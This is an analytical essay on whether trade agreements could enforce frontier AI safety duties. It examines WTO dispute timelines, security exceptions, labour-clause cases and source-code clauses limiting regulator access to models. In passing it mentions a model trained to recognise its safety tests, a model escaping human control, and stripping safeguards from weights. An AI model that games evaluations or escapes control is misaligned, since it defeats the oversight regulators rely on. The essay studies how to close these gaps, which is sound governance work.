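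A trade panel can ask any person or organisation for information, and governments "should" answer promptly and fully. But it has no inspectors and no power to enter a laboratory or seize records. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and found inspection and monitoring powers vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could watch some of each other's facilities around the clock. A trade panel's powers are closer to those under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite that convention until defectors exposed it.

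In a real case from October 2018, Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was letting the broadcaster beoutQ pirate the programmes of a Qatari sports channel. As in the example, a government had failed to act against a private firm. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the ruling. Saudi Arabia refused to hold consultations, but the panel went ahead. The evidence included letters from football leagues and a technical report that traced the pirated programmes to particular satellite frequencies. In June 2020 the panel found that Saudi Arabia should have applied criminal procedures to the pirates. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 after restoring diplomatic relations.

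Qatar waited 20 months for a report that never became binding. It also had an easier task than A, because outsiders could record the pirates' broadcasts and trace the signal, while a skipped test leaves nothing to record.

If everyone in the example kept to the normal time limits, A would have a binding report after about 14 months and could retaliate after about 31. At the pace Bacchus and Lester found, retaliation would start after 30 to 55 months. The urgent track could produce a report in seven or eight months, but B might then get more than a year to comply. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. If it had published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), no government could recall the copies.

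Even if B lost, it could test the model the week after the ruling, report the results and owe A nothing. The procedure is designed to end a breach, so a government risks little by committing one and stopping when a panel tells it to.

### Why retaliation would miss the harm

If B refused to comply, A could suspend concessions, but only at a level "equivalent" to the harm B's breach did to A's benefits under the agreement. Arbitrators usually measure this harm as lost trade. Suppose B's developer saved two months by skipping the test and took $30 million a year in sales from a competitor in A that had tested its own model. A could then impose tariffs that reduced B's exports to A by about $30 million a year.

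This rule stops a strong country from using a small breach as an excuse for a trade war, and in tariff disputes it roughly restores the original bargain. But A signed the safety clause because an untested model might help someone carry out a biological attack, not to protect its software sales, and the risk of an attack has no obvious trade value.

A could try to calculate its expected loss. If an attack would cost A $1 trillion and the release raised the probability of an attack by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million. If the increase were 1 in a million, the loss would be $1 million, and if it were 1 in 100, the loss would be $10 billion. Experts could defend very different figures, and an arbitrator would have no established method for choosing between them. The arbitrator would also leave out the risk to other countries. If A had no AI industry and had lost no trade, the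 permitted retaliation might be zero.

WTO rules give A some choice about where to retaliate. It should start in the sector where the breach occurred. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can turn to other sectors, and in serious cases to a different WTO agreement. For instance, A could raise tariffs on B's cars over a breach in AI services. That would make cars more expensive for A's own consumers and would not take the model offline.

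### The security exception

B's best defence would probably be national security. The security exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The exception also lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those interests. The WTO's agreement on services has a very similar exception.

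Until 2019 no panel had ruled on how far governments can judge security claims for themselves. The question came up when Ukraine complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia hardly defended the restrictions and argued that a panel has nothing left to decide once a government invokes security.

The panel in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* disagreed, reasoning that the list of circumstances would be pointless if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. A panel therefore has to check whether they do. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. A government can largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the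 less the situation resembles war, the more precisely it has to explain those interests. Its measures need only be a plausible way of protecting them, and the government judges whether the measures are necessary.

Russia met this test because the UN General Assembly had already described the situation as involving armed conflict. It therefore won the case, even though it had lost the argument about who decides.

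The US has never accepted the ruling. In 2019 it called the report seriously flawed and told other members that each government judges for itself what its security requires. Its paper *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exception. Under the key passage, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), panels would only "note the invocation" and would not review it. During negotiations over the original text in 1947, the American delegate warned that too broad an exception would "permit anything under the sun". Unlike the US, China accepted in the Russian case that the panel could review the claim, though it urged extreme caution.

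In the worked example, B might argue that its armed forces needed the model quickly because of tension with a rival. The services exception covers services that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and several frontier developers work for armed forces. Under the 2019 ruling, A would have a decent answer, because military urgency may explain an early delivery to the army but hardly explains an untested release to the public. The Saudi case supports this answer. The panel accepted the security defence for measures that kept the Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, because Saudi Arabia was cutting off all contact with Qatar. It rejected the defence for the failure to prosecute the pirates, which had no plausible connection with that policy.

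B's defence would be much stronger if only its armed forces used the model, or if B were racing a rival during a real crisis. A government under that pressure is also more likely to skip a test, so the exception could excuse the conduct that a safety clause most needs to prevent. If panels followed the US view, B would win even in the easy case of the public release.

The right to withhold information may cause more trouble than the right to act. It is not limited to listed circumstances, so a panel following the reasoning of the 2019 ruling would have little to check. B could withhold the test results, the computing records and its reasons for withholding them.

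Newer trade agreements often go further. The security clause of the USMCA, the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, has no list and covers any measure that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security. RCEP keeps a list but adds the protection of critical public infrastructure, such as power and communications. Under an agreement like the USMCA, a government could escape a safety clause by invoking security.

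### What better drafting could fix

Supporters of the trade channel can reply that a ruling is useful even without retaliation. A panel can publicly establish that a government broke a commitment, which no AI safety summit can do. The Saudi report is still on the record, although members never adopted it. A losing government also has to keep reporting on its progress until it complies. In November 2026 the US was still reporting on a steel case that Japan had won in 2001. The reporting requirement keeps a breach in public view, but a government can tolerate the embarrassment for 25 years.

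Lack of expertise is easier to fix. WTO panels can already consult specialists or appoint an expert review group to write a report on a technical question. Citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve in such a group unless both sides agree or the panel cannot find the expertise elsewhere. This rule could exclude many of the best-qualified AI evaluators in a case between two countries with leading AI companies, but a safety clause could set up a list of approved experts in advance.

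Drafters could also replace the parts of the procedure that suit AI worst.

| Weakness | Possible replacement | What governments would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling takes years | A standing panel rules within 30 days, and the release stops until it does | A mistaken complaint could cost a company weeks of sales |
| The panel cannot inspect | Its experts can examine the model and the test records under secrecy rules | Foreign experts would see commercial and perhaps state secrets |
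| Retaliation has to match lost trade | A fixed fine for each day the model is available without a test | The fine could far exceed the complainant's loss |
| A government can plead security | The exception does not apply to public releases | The government would lose the last word on part of its security policy |

The shorter deadline would need a new procedure rather than a faster version of the old one. Bacchus and Lester proposed cutting compulsory consultations, the second panel meeting and the comments on the draft report, and appointing permanent panel chairs. They hoped these changes would shorten a case like the one on washing machines, but only to two and a half or three years. The US labour case against Guatemala is a warning about delay, while the USMCA's mechanism for labour complaints about individual factories offers a faster model.

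The fine is probably the most useful change, because it would remove the need to put a price on catastrophe and would make a breach expensive from the first day. The narrower security exception is the hardest to get, because a government that wants panels merely to take note of its security claims is unlikely to give them up for its most advanced technology.

With all four changes, a panel could enforce a duty to test before public release. It could also rule on a government's failure to alert its partners to a serious incident it knew about, but only if the incident came to light. It could only partly enforce shared risk thresholds. Panels can apply a threshold that governments have agreed on, but WTO rules forbid them from adding to or reducing the obligations in an agreement, so they could not update a threshold that better algorithms had made obsolete.

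Trade dispute settlement still could not verify compliance. The experts listed in the table could examine a model after a complaint, but nobody can complain about a model they don't know exists. Finding a secret training run takes continuous monitoring of chips and data centres, which a panel that meets for one case at a time cannot provide.

An agreed halt would be harder still to enforce. A government can make up for a missed test by running it later, but if it breaks a halt and a model escapes human control, no ruling can undo the escape. A government would also be most likely to break a halt when it believed a rival was about to do the same, and its defence on security grounds would then be strong.

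## What do labour and environmental clauses show?

Governments began attaching labour and environmental promises to trade agreements in the 1990s. NAFTA, which took effect between the US, Canada and Mexico in 1994, dealt with workers' rights only in a side agreement, which Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes as non-enforceable. Later agreements moved such promises into the main text, and some added a dispute procedure. These promises are the closest precedent for an AI safety clause, because people care about labour rights, forests and AI safety mostly for reasons other than trade.

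Governments have seldom tested these clauses before a panel. Boisson de Chazournes and Lee (2022), in *The European Union–Korea Free Trade Agreement Sustainable Development Proceeding*, counted only two such disputes, one against Guatemala and one against Korea, and both were about labour. Environmental clauses often use the same soft verbs as AI clauses. In the EU–Vietnam agreement, for example, the two sides "reaffirm" their commitment to the Paris climate agreement and "shall cooperate" on matters such as carbon pricing. (The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a different kind of arrangement, an environmental treaty that uses trade restrictions.)

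### Guatemala: nine years and a defeat

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala was not enforcing its own labour laws. CAFTA-DR, Guatemala's trade agreement with the US, four other Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, required it to enforce them. The US asked for an arbitral panel in August 2011. The panel formed in November 2012, but the two governments suspended its work for most of the next two years while they talked. One panellist resigned in 2015. The panel's final report, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), came out nine years after the complaint.

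The US lost its case against Guatemala, although the facts seemed to favour it. Guatemalan employers had fired workers who tried to organise unions, and the courts had ordered the employers to take them back but had not enforced the orders. The panel found failures of this kind at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers.

Under CAFTA-DR, a failure to enforce labour law is a breach only if it is "sustained or recurring" and happens "in a manner affecting trade". Guatemala argued that the second condition required proof of changed prices or trade flows. The US argued that any saving on labour costs by an exporter was enough. The panel took a middle position, ruling that a failure affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer that exports to another member or competes with imports from one. The US did not have to put an exact figure on the advantage, and the panel was willing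 to infer it from the circumstances.

| Employer | What the courts failed to enforce | Did the panel find a competitive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Four cargo-handling companies at the Port of Quetzal | Orders to reinstate groups of workers fired for union activity | No. Nothing showed that exporters paid lower fees as a result |
| Avandia (clothing) | Reinstatement of nine workers, the entire leadership of a new union. Nine months later only two were back, in lesser jobs | Yes. The firm no longer had to fear a union for a substantial period |
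| Fribo (clothing) | Prompt reinstatement of 15 workers, who returned after about three months, and back pay for seven of them | No. Nothing showed that the delay had weakened the union |
| Alianza (clothing) | Reinstatement of one worker | No. The panel could not assume that one case would deter the others |
| Solesa (rubber) | Reinstatement of two workers | No. Nothing showed that the firm traded with another member |

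The US had therefore proved a trade effect at one employer out of eight, and one case did not amount to a recurring failure that affected trade. The panel also rejected a second claim, about poor labour inspections, because it found only one failure.

Part of the problem was evidence. Most of the information that would have shown a cost advantage was in the employers' own accounts, which the panel could not make anyone disclose. The US had also partly redacted some exhibits, and the panel could not order it to hand over the full versions. A case about an AI developer would face both problems, because the company holds the records and witnesses may want to stay anonymous.

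The ruling matters beyond Guatemala because many other labour clauses contain similar wording, as *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) points out. LeClercq (2021), in *The Panel Report under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices*, calls the standard of proof "impossibly high". That may be slightly unfair to the panel, since the US offered no evidence on several points, such as how much cargo handling contributed to exporters' costs, although it took nine years to establish this.

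### What the trade test would do to an AI case

Suppose a safety clause required governments to have frontier models tested, but only where failing to do so affected trade. A developer in state B builds a dangerous model, nobody tests it, and the developer never exports it. Whether state A could win a case against state B would depend on what else the developer did with the model.

If the developer sold the model only within B, A would have a chance of winning. The Guatemala test also covers companies that compete with imports, so A could argue that skipping the safety test gave the developer an advantage over A's own companies in B's market. A two-month head start might be a large enough advantage, but the money saved on testing might not be, because it would probably be small compared with the cost of training the model.

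A's case would be harder to prove if the developer kept the model in-house and used it to speed up its own research. A would have to show that the model had improved the products the developer sold abroad, and nearly all the evidence would be inside the company. If a government laboratory built the model and sold nothing, A would lose however dangerous the model was, because there would be no breach if no company had gained a competitive advantage.

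The requirement that a failure be "sustained or recurring" would also be a problem for AI, where even one failure may be unacceptable. The panel accepted that a single failure could qualify if it went on for long enough, but one skipped test before one release looks more like an isolated event.

The draft clause based on DEPA's wording avoids these problems because it contains neither condition. Governments that insist on a link to trade could at least reverse the burden of proof, as the USMCA does for labour. According to LeClercq, the USMCA requires the accused government to show that the violation had nothing to do with traded sectors. This would help A with the in-house model but not with the government laboratory, since B could easily show that the laboratory traded nothing.

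### Korea: no penalty, but some results

The EU complained in December 2018 that Korea's trade union law violated freedom of association and that Korea had done too little to ratify four core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. A panel under the EU-Korea trade agreement reported in January 2021, about 25 months later. The panel had 90 days to report but took more than a year, partly because its first chair died and the pandemic began.

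Much like Guatemala, Korea argued that the agreement's labour and environment chapter applies to "trade-related aspects of labour" and that the EU had not tried to show any effect on trade. The panel rejected this defence because Korea had promised to respect workers' rights in accordance with its obligations as an ILO member, and those obligations cover all workers, whether or not they make anything for export. The panel then found three features of Korea's union law inconsistent with freedom of association.

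Governments can agree to limit a labour promise to traded sectors, and LeClercq, a former ILO lawyer, thinks the panel had no right to override that limit or to act as the ILO's enforcer. The two rulings leave negotiators with little certainty, because the panels looked at labour chapters built on the same ILO declaration and reached opposite conclusions about what the chapters were for. Negotiators who want an AI clause to cover models used only domestically would have to write that into the clause explicitly.

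The EU lost on the second point. Korea had promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the conventions, and the panel read this as a best-endeavours duty that left Korea free to choose how to pursue ratification. Korea had still not ratified four conventions after years of membership, but the panel did not consider this proof of a breach. This is the most direct evidence available of how a panel might treat the similarly soft duty in DEPA's AI article.

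The panel's recommendations were not binding, and the EU could not have raised tariffs if Korea had ignored them. Korea had already changed parts of its union law in December 2020, and in April 2021 it ratified three of the four conventions. It left out the fourth, on forced labour, because of a conflict with Korean law on prison labour, according to Agence Europe's *Seoul ratifies three fundamental conventions of International Labour Organization*.

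*The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* treats these changes as a result of the case. Boisson de Chazournes and Lee are more careful, but they also see the outcome as evidence that a procedure without sanctions can work. They have a stake in that conclusion, as both sat on the panel. The panel noted that Korea had been working towards ratification since 2017, before the EU complained, so the case probably sped up a change the government already wanted. It is weaker evidence of how such a procedure would affect a government determined to resist.

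The Korean panel could also apply the standards of the ILO, which had spent decades working out what freedom of association means in practice. An AI panel could not do the same, because no comparable body of rules exists for testing frontier models. Under Meltzer's division of labour, a panel could apply standards in this way, but only after technical bodies had written them.

### Mexico: penalties for a single factory

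The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, introduced the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism to avoid a repeat of the Guatemala case. The mechanism allows the US to act against a single workplace in Mexico that denies its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively.

Anyone can start a case by sending a petition to the US government. A committee led by the Department of Labor and the US Trade Representative then has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the US asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments have 10 days to agree on a remedy. If they cannot, the US can ask for a panel of labour experts.

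The penalties apply to the goods or services of the workplace concerned. The US can withdraw tariff preferences for the goods, impose a fine or, after repeated violations, refuse the goods entry. It can also suspend the final settlement of customs duties on a factory's goods before a violation is proved. The factory can usually keep exporting, but its customers no longer know how much duty they will owe.

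A recent case shows how quickly this can happen. On 10 September 2026, the US committee received a petition from a Mexican union about Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes textiles for cars. The allegations included threats and unlawful dismissals. On 13 October, the US asked Mexico to investigate and suspended the customs settlement, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) and *Labor* (2026), a case tracker by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals.

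Some cases take longer. At Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker, two dismissed workers petitioned in October 2025, and Mexico concluded in January 2026 that nobody had violated their rights. The two governments still agreed in October 2026 on a plan for 12 workers to get their jobs back with full pay or receive severance. The case took almost a year, which is slow for the workers but about a ninth as long as the Guatemala case.

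The US brought two cases in 2021, four in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). By 12 November 2026 the total had reached 52, including cases from Canada. Mexico had finished 49 investigations, found no violation in 14 of them and closed 33 cases, according to Mexican labour ministry figures in La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). By early October the US and Mexico had agreed on 14 formal remediation plans.

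Only three cases have produced a panel decision. In the first, about the strike-hit San Martín mine, the panel decided in April 2024 that it had no jurisdiction. *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision* (Kagan, 2024) counts this as a defeat for the US. Panels found violations in the other two, in August 2025 and March 2026. Nearly all the other cases ended in negotiation or without a finding. *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (Trade Justice Network, 2026) credits the mechanism with dozens of victories but criticises flawed investigations and excessive delays by panels.

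### Did the clauses change anything?

Brookings reports that by August 2025 workers had gained a new union or a new or better collective agreement in 11 of 32 concluded cases. In the car industry, unions used the mechanism in 19 cases and won eight major agreements covering 21,348 workers. Wages under these agreements rose by 8.5% on average, while inflation was 5.5%. The US government estimated in January 2025 that 42,000 workers had benefited through back pay, reinstatement or fair union elections.

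That number is less than 1% of Mexico's manufacturing workforce of more than 5 million. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, quoted in the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*, says the mechanism has had an impact in some places but has not changed the situation of the Mexican working class. *From Linkages to Disconnects* (2026) is more positive, finding significant improvements, particularly in industries that employer-controlled unions had long dominated. Both can be right, since a remedy that works well at 40 or 50 workplaces will hardly show up in national figures.

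It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement the mechanism caused. Workers who file a petition tend to be organised already, and the US takes up only petitions with credible evidence. Some of these workers might have won a raise without US help. A convincing study would compare them with workers at similar factories whose petitions the US narrowly rejected. But counting only the cases misses employers who behaved better because they feared one. Brookings suggests this fear may have helped an independent union to organise a 3M factory that never faced a petition.

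The same selection problem affects any comparison between countries. Governments that accept a strict clause on forests or emissions had often already planned to protect forests or cut emissions. If deforestation then falls, researchers may credit the clause with the effect of a policy the government would have adopted anyway. They can reduce the problem by comparing countries that were equally likely to accept such a clause. For forests, they can measure the result with decades of satellite images, but for AI safety they would have neither a long record nor an agreed measure.

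Mexico's experience also suggests that a trade agreement can have its greatest effect before it enters into force. The US pressed Mexico on labour rights during the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks of 2015 and 2016 and again during the NAFTA renegotiation. Together with pressure from Mexican unions and the ILO, this led to a constitutional reform in 2017 and a new labour law in 2019, which gave workers a secret vote on their unions and contracts and created independent labour courts. These changes applied across the country rather than to a few dozen factories. A government that wanted its trade partner to have a competent AI testing body could likewise ask for one before signing, while it still had a tariff cut to offer.

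### A rapid response mechanism for AI developers

A version for AI would let a government act against one developer or data centre without accusing a whole country. It could keep the open petition system and short deadlines, but would need different sources of evidence and different penalties.

Labour petitions usually come from people who saw the violation, often because the violation was their own firing. An AI developer's employees may know that the company skipped a test, but confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing valuable shares could keep them quiet. The treaty would have to allow anonymous reports and protect employees who come forward. The US already takes anonymous tips about Mexican factories through a hotline, although it rarely opens a case based on an anonymous tip alone.

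Somebody would then have to investigate. Mexico's labour ministry visits workplaces, interviews employees and checks documents. An AI investigator would need access to the model, the test results and the records of computing use, as well as staff who could tell a serious test from a superficial one. The developer's own government would investigate first, and it might be proud of the company or depend on it. Mexico had less reason to protect any one car-parts factory, yet it increasingly asks the US for more evidence before accepting a claim.

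The penalty would need the most redesign, because customs officers can target goods from one factory but a cloud service never passes through customs. The importing government could instead stop the developer from signing new customers, exclude it from public contracts or make existing customers pay into a blocked account until the case is over. One case under the mechanism has already involved a service company, a trucking firm that moves Hyundai products across the border. Rethink Trade (2026), which filed the complaint with the drivers' union in June 2025, reports that workers fired for union activity got their jobs back with back pay.

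The penalty would be more effective if it targeted the developer rather than a data centre. A data centre is easy to find, but a company can train a model in one and run it in another, or rent space from someone else. The penalty should therefore apply to the model wherever it is trained or run. It would also have to take effect when a complaint is filed, as the customs measure does in Mexico. It would have to go further than that measure and block the model's release because, although a late remedy can still help a fired worker, it would come too late once a model is published.

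Political power may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. The Mexican mechanism works largely because Mexican factories depend on American buyers. It is also lopsided. Mexico can bring a case about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the US labour board, and so far every case has concerned Mexico. A useful AI version would have to expose American developers to foreign complaints, which the US has not accepted for its factories. In July 2026 the US also declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, so the agreement remains in force but is subject to annual reviews.

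### How far the comparison holds

Labour and environmental rules suit enforcement through trade agreements because violations can be observed. Workers know when they have been fired, and satellites can photograph cleared forests. The damage also builds up gradually, so a government that acts late can still protect the remaining trees or the next group of workers. A dangerous AI model may give no outward sign before it causes harm, and that harm could be sudden and affect countries outside the agreement.

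Some AI safety duties are as easy to check as labour duties. It is as easy to check whether a government has set up a testing body, given it legal powers and published a report as it is to check whether Korea has ratified a convention. A secret training run is harder to check, and the labour cases include nothing closely comparable.

An AI mechanism would have one advantage over a labour mechanism, because only a small number of developers can train frontier models. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of them, which would be impossible for Mexico's factories. But they would have to be much more thorough, because an AI mechanism that missed a single catastrophic model would have failed at its main purpose. A labour mechanism can miss most violations and still be worth having for the workers it helps.

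## Do digital trade rules limit AI oversight, and who shaped them?

Many digital trade agreements restrict what a government can make a foreign software company reveal. The main restriction is the source-code clause, which bars governments from demanding a foreign firm's source code (the instructions programmers write) as a condition of selling its software. Negotiators wanted to protect trade secrets, but critics fear the clause will also keep regulators from inspecting AI.

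The source code clause is a smaller obstacle to oversight of frontier AI than most critics suggest. Testers can learn a lot about a model without its source code, and some newer agreements let regulators demand the code before release. However, the American version of the clause is stricter, and an industry association wants it to protect model weights too.

### What the clause forbids

The American version is Article 19.16 of the USMCA. According to the text in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), no member may require access to software's source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps that solves a problem or obtains a result, which describes almost any program.

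Article 11 of the EU–Singapore agreement contains a similar ban but does not mention algorithms. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, doubts that the omission matters much, because an algorithm written in source code is source code anyway.

Both clauses protect only software owned by a person or company from another member. The USMCA therefore limits what Canada and Mexico can demand from American developers, but the US can still inspect American-owned code. Article 11 does not protect American or Chinese developers in the EU, unless perhaps a Singaporean subsidiary owns the software. The clauses that matter most for frontier AI are therefore the ones the US has signed, including one in a 2019 agreement with Japan that, according to Irion, largely copies the USMCA clause.

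The exceptions differ more than the bans do.

| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU–Singapore, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the code | Regulators and judicial authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, courts and bodies that certify products, including private ones with delegated powers |
| On what occasion | A "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" | An investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, before or after sale |
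| For what purpose | No stated limit | Enforcing laws with a legitimate public policy objective, which can include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" |
| Protection for the company | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure; the code stays a trade secret | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |

The main problem with the exception is the word "specific." If a Canadian regulator suspected that an American model helped criminals write malware, it could open a case and demand the code. But a Canadian law requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling a model would do what the clause forbids, and the exception would probably not cover it. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, note that critics fault the US agreements for allowing access only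 case by case. The EU–Singapore agreement avoids this by allowing access "either prior to or following" a sale.

A careful regulator might still find a way to inspect models routinely under the USMCA. The exception does not require suspicion of wrongdoing, and it covers an "inspection" as well as an "investigation", so the regulator could open a separate inspection of each frontier model before release. This would be impractical for thousands of hiring tools, but there are few frontier models. A panel might object that an inspection required of every model is not "specific". It is unclear whether a panel would take that view, because none seems to have ruled on the USMCA's digital trade chapter. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no completed panel report by October 2026.

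The CPTPP's source-code clause is narrower because it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. But it is also stricter, because its exception lets governments require changes to source code without letting them see it. The US is not a member, so the clause does not protect American-owned models. RCEP and DEPA have no source-code clause, so DEPA's members could add a binding duty to test models without conflicting with one in that agreement.

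### A worked example: three requests for access

Suppose Canada passes a law requiring a regulator to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. An American company wants to sell a model there, and the regulator asks for more access at each step.

It first asks to test the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Without seeing the code, its testers send thousands of prompts and check whether the answers would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

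Irion argues that the clause protects APIs too, because programmers write them in source code. Jones and colleagues consider this a reasonable reading, since the agreements do not define source code, and they recommend excluding APIs explicitly. But applying the clause to a safety test seems a stretch. A tester who reads a model's answers does not gain access to the developer's source code, just as someone who uses a cash machine does not gain access to the bank's. Panels also have to consider a treaty's purpose, and answers to test prompts would not let a competitor copy the program. The regulator would have a weaker case if it demanded the API's own code.

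Next, suppose the model does suspiciously well on its tests. To find out whether the company trained it to recognise them, the regulator asks for the training code, the programs that feed data to the model and adjust it. Training code is source code in the ordinary sense, but the clause only forbids a government to demand the source code of software as a condition for selling "that software" or products containing it. The company sells access to the finished model and keeps the training code to itself, so the regulator could argue that the training code isn't the software on sale and that the model doesn't contain it.

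The company would reply that this leaves its most valuable code unprotected, which the negotiators can hardly have wanted. It could also argue that the model carries out an algorithm that the training code expresses. A panel could accept either reading. The clause almost certainly does protect the code that runs the model for customers.

Finally, the regulator asks for the model's weights. Testers can use them to examine what happens inside the model and to retrain it to see what a thief could do after removing its safeguards. Jones and colleagues note that this deeper access allows a more thorough assessment, although outside auditors can usually test only a model's answers.

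Weights do not fit the usual meaning of source code, because they are numbers learned in training, not instructions written by a programmer. Jones and colleagues point out that some experts use "code" to include machine-learning models, so a broader reading is possible. Ruiz Diaz (2025) goes further in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement*, a study for Martin Schirdewan, co-chair of the Left group in the European Parliament. The study treats training data and model parameters as protected, although Article 11 mentions neither.

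Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants the USMCA to stop governments from requesting information on weights as a condition for market access. This request also suggests that the existing clause does not clearly cover weights, since the CCIA would have less reason to ask if it did.

The table shows what the regulator could do if a panel decided that the clause did apply.

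| Request | Does the clause apply? | Could the USMCA exception help? | Could the EU–Singapore exception help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through an API | Probably not | Yes, in an inspection of one named model | Yes |
| Training code | Unclear | Yes, to follow up the suspicious result; probably not if the law demanded it from everyone | Yes, in both cases |
| Weights | Probably not | As for training code, if a panel treated weights as code | Yes |

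Canada could also invoke the general exception for protecting life or health. Jones and colleagues cite legal scholars who think AI regulators should rely on such exceptions only for high-risk systems. That would seriously limit inspections of shopping or hiring software, but a model that could help with a biological attack is the kind of case they have in mind. Canada would have to prove that it needed the code, which would be difficult while governments lack agreed testing standards. Its other defence would be the USMCA's broad security exception, which could help a regulator enforce a safety duty but could also let a government escape one.

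### How the EU's powers compare

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission all three kinds of access. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient. The Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". It must give reasons and set a deadline, and a company that refuses can face a fine.

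A further regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), describes this access in more detail: it includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it is running. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get as much access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which stops the company from learning what the test involves.

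These powers fit the trade rules fairly well. Under the AI Act, the Commission makes a reasoned request about a particular model, which resembles the "specific" inspection that the USMCA allows. The Act does not require every developer to hand over its code before release. A company might argue that access is still a condition for selling in practice, because in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market if it finds signs of an infringement. But Article 11 would allow the request under its exception for inspections, and it would not normally apply to an American developer at all.

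Canada could copy this approach. A law that let its regulator demand code or weights from any frontier developer, with reasons given each time, would be much less likely to breach the USMCA than a law that required all frontier developers to hand them over.

### Other digital trade rules that affect frontier AI

The source-code clause gets most of the attention, but the rule on the location of computing facilities could be a bigger problem for verification. Article 19.12 of the USMCA forbids a member to require companies from another member to use computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there. If Canada allowed the most dangerous models to serve Canadian customers only from data centres its inspectors could visit, it would break this rule. The article has no exception of its own, so Canada would have to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions.

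The USMCA also protects the transfer of business information across borders, and a model's weights are information. A government that banned the export of a dangerous model's weights would have to show that the ban was necessary for a legitimate objective and no stricter than needed. The government would have a good case if the model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

Under the EU–Singapore agreement, either side could require a safety licence for frontier models. The agreement bars them from requiring prior authorisation for a service solely because a company provides it online, but a footnote allows authorisation on other policy grounds.

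### Do the exceptions go far enough?

Supporters of source-code clauses want to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies hand over their know-how in return for market access. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) identified demands for source code as part of this problem in China, according to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact Finding Investigation*. A company might reasonably fear that a certification office would pass its code to a local competitor. The Internet Association, an industry group, argues in *USMCA Supercharging Digital Trade for American Businesses and Workers* that the clause prevents such abuse and still allows regulators to make specific requests.

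The critics have a good reply to the first half of this argument. Irion observes that the EU, Japan, the UK and the US put the clause into agreements with one another, although none of them is known for forcing companies to hand over technology. Jones and colleagues add that the governments that do force companies to hand it over have not signed agreements with the clause. Copyright and trade secret law already protect source code, and companies can enforce those laws themselves, which they cannot do with a trade agreement. The clause's direct benefits so far look small, and its main value to its supporters is probably as a template for future talks with countries such as China.

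Industry also argues that the exceptions are sufficient, and this holds up better for recent European agreements than some critics allow. *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the European Parliament for approving the agreement in November 2025 and refusing to ask the EU's top court whether it is legal. It warns that the source-code exceptions are subject to trade proportionality tests. The exception to the data-transfer rules does contain such a test, forbidding restrictions greater than necessary, but the source-code exception for regulators does not. Only the separate exception for competition cases requires access to be "proportionate and targeted".

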